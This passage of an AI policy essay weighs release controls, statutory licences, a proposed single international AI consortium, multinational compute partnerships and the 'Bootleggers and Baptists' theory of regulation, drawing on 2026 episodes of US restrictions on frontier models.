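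Release controls can drive customers to developers the controls don't cover. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a forecast by a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that the June restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese developers. Tech Policy Press argues that few foreign businesses will depend heavily on a model that Washington can switch off overnight. In June, for example, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model and lost it ten days later, according to *Access is Not Safety* by Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey. Release controls could increase harm if such customers move to models with weaker safeguards.

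### Licences set by law

Many critics of the present system want Congress to replace it with a better one set out in law. Anthropic, which lost the most in June, still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power for the executive to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

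Licences for pubs or cannabis shops can limit the number of sellers, as Ontario's cap did. An AI licence of this kind would be open to every developer that passes a safety test, so in principle licences need not be scarce or give their holders the windfall that scarcity brings.

The free-market James Madison Institute opposes even this because it expects any regulatory choke point to become a tool of political power for later administrations. Conner, who supports a statute, warns that under secret rules an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, give it the latest models and refuse them to the Democrats. When a bar owner unjustly loses a licence for political reasons, other people in the town can still buy alcohol elsewhere. Whoever decides who may use the most capable AI could gain an advantage over everyone else.

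The institute prefers the voluntary tests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. These tests need no new law, and they are cheaper and harder to abuse. But the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its launch, even though the company had tested the model's safeguards with the US government in the preceding weeks. Voluntary testing therefore did not protect Anthropic from an arbitrary decision. It also doesn't protect the public from companies that decline to take part.

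A statute could limit abuse of this power without removing it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licence for a model's weights should carry free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. American courts have long required censors to use clear standards, decide promptly and justify a refusal in court. The June directive met none of these requirements, since it arrived late on a Friday afternoon without specific reasons. However, such protections might force a government with good secret evidence of a danger to reveal it or allow the model's release.

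### A single developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further and propose that only one international institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development, share the benefits and leave narrower AI systems to the market. This is the closest AI equivalent to a retail monopoly, but it would control development as well as sale.

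The case for government control follows from the race models. A developer with no competitor has no competitive reason to cut safety, and it could choose the slower pace that rivals in Gan's model can reach only by agreement. It also could no longer use the excuse that others will build the technology anyway.

The proposal would have to cover nearly every developer, since one outside the consortium might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The chip evidence suggests that this would be difficult. The United States and China would both have to join, and each would have to trust that the other was not still developing AI in secret.

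Even a consortium with full coverage could fail. Members who share the benefits would have a reason to press it to move quickly, and South Carolina's dispensaries showed how corrupt a politically controlled monopoly can become. Sole control of the most powerful technology in the world would be a far greater prize than a state's liquor trade, and nobody outside the consortium could build a comparable model to check its claims. Accepting that risk to avoid a race would be wise only if the race were very dangerous, as the proposal's supporters believe.

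Hatz and colleagues propose a more modest partnership in which mid-sized countries such as Sweden pool their chips, energy and researchers to build frontier models. New methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has shown that the most attractive of these methods works at the scale of the largest models. Europe has about a tenth of America's computing capacity for AI. Members of the partnership would no longer depend on American permission and, in the researchers' view, could pursue goals other than beating competitors. They concede that the partnership would not be safer by default.

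A government-owned developer set up to reduce harm would have no power to stop others from releasing frontier AI, so the objections to a new private developer would also apply to it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Governments may also adopt a control because it benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, profited because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. Yandle argued that regulation is most likely to last when it has both kinds of supporter.

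In AI, the Baptists are the campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the obvious candidates for bootleggers are the large developers, which could gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. If the tests for a licence cost $20 million, they would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year and 40% from one that earns $50 million. A ban on open weights would help the large companies even more, because it would remove free models that compete with theirs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) finds that large companies already have a similar advantage, because they have read the government's secret rules and most open-source developers have not.

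The events of June fit Yandle's account less well. Anthropic lost its two best products for almost three weeks, OpenAI had to postpone a launch, and both complained. But a company that dislikes unpredictable controls can still gain from predictable ones it helped to write. Anthropic's call for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers appears sincere, and such rules would also bind its competitors.

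A rule can work even if some of its supporters profit from it. Sunday closing probably reduced drinking even while it enriched bootleggers, since people tend to drink more when shops open for an extra day. An AI licence could likewise favour large companies and still prevent a disaster. Exempting small models, publishing the criteria and paying for the tests out of public funds would all reduce what large companies gain from the licence. By Yandle's logic, these measures would also lose it some of its most useful support in Congress.
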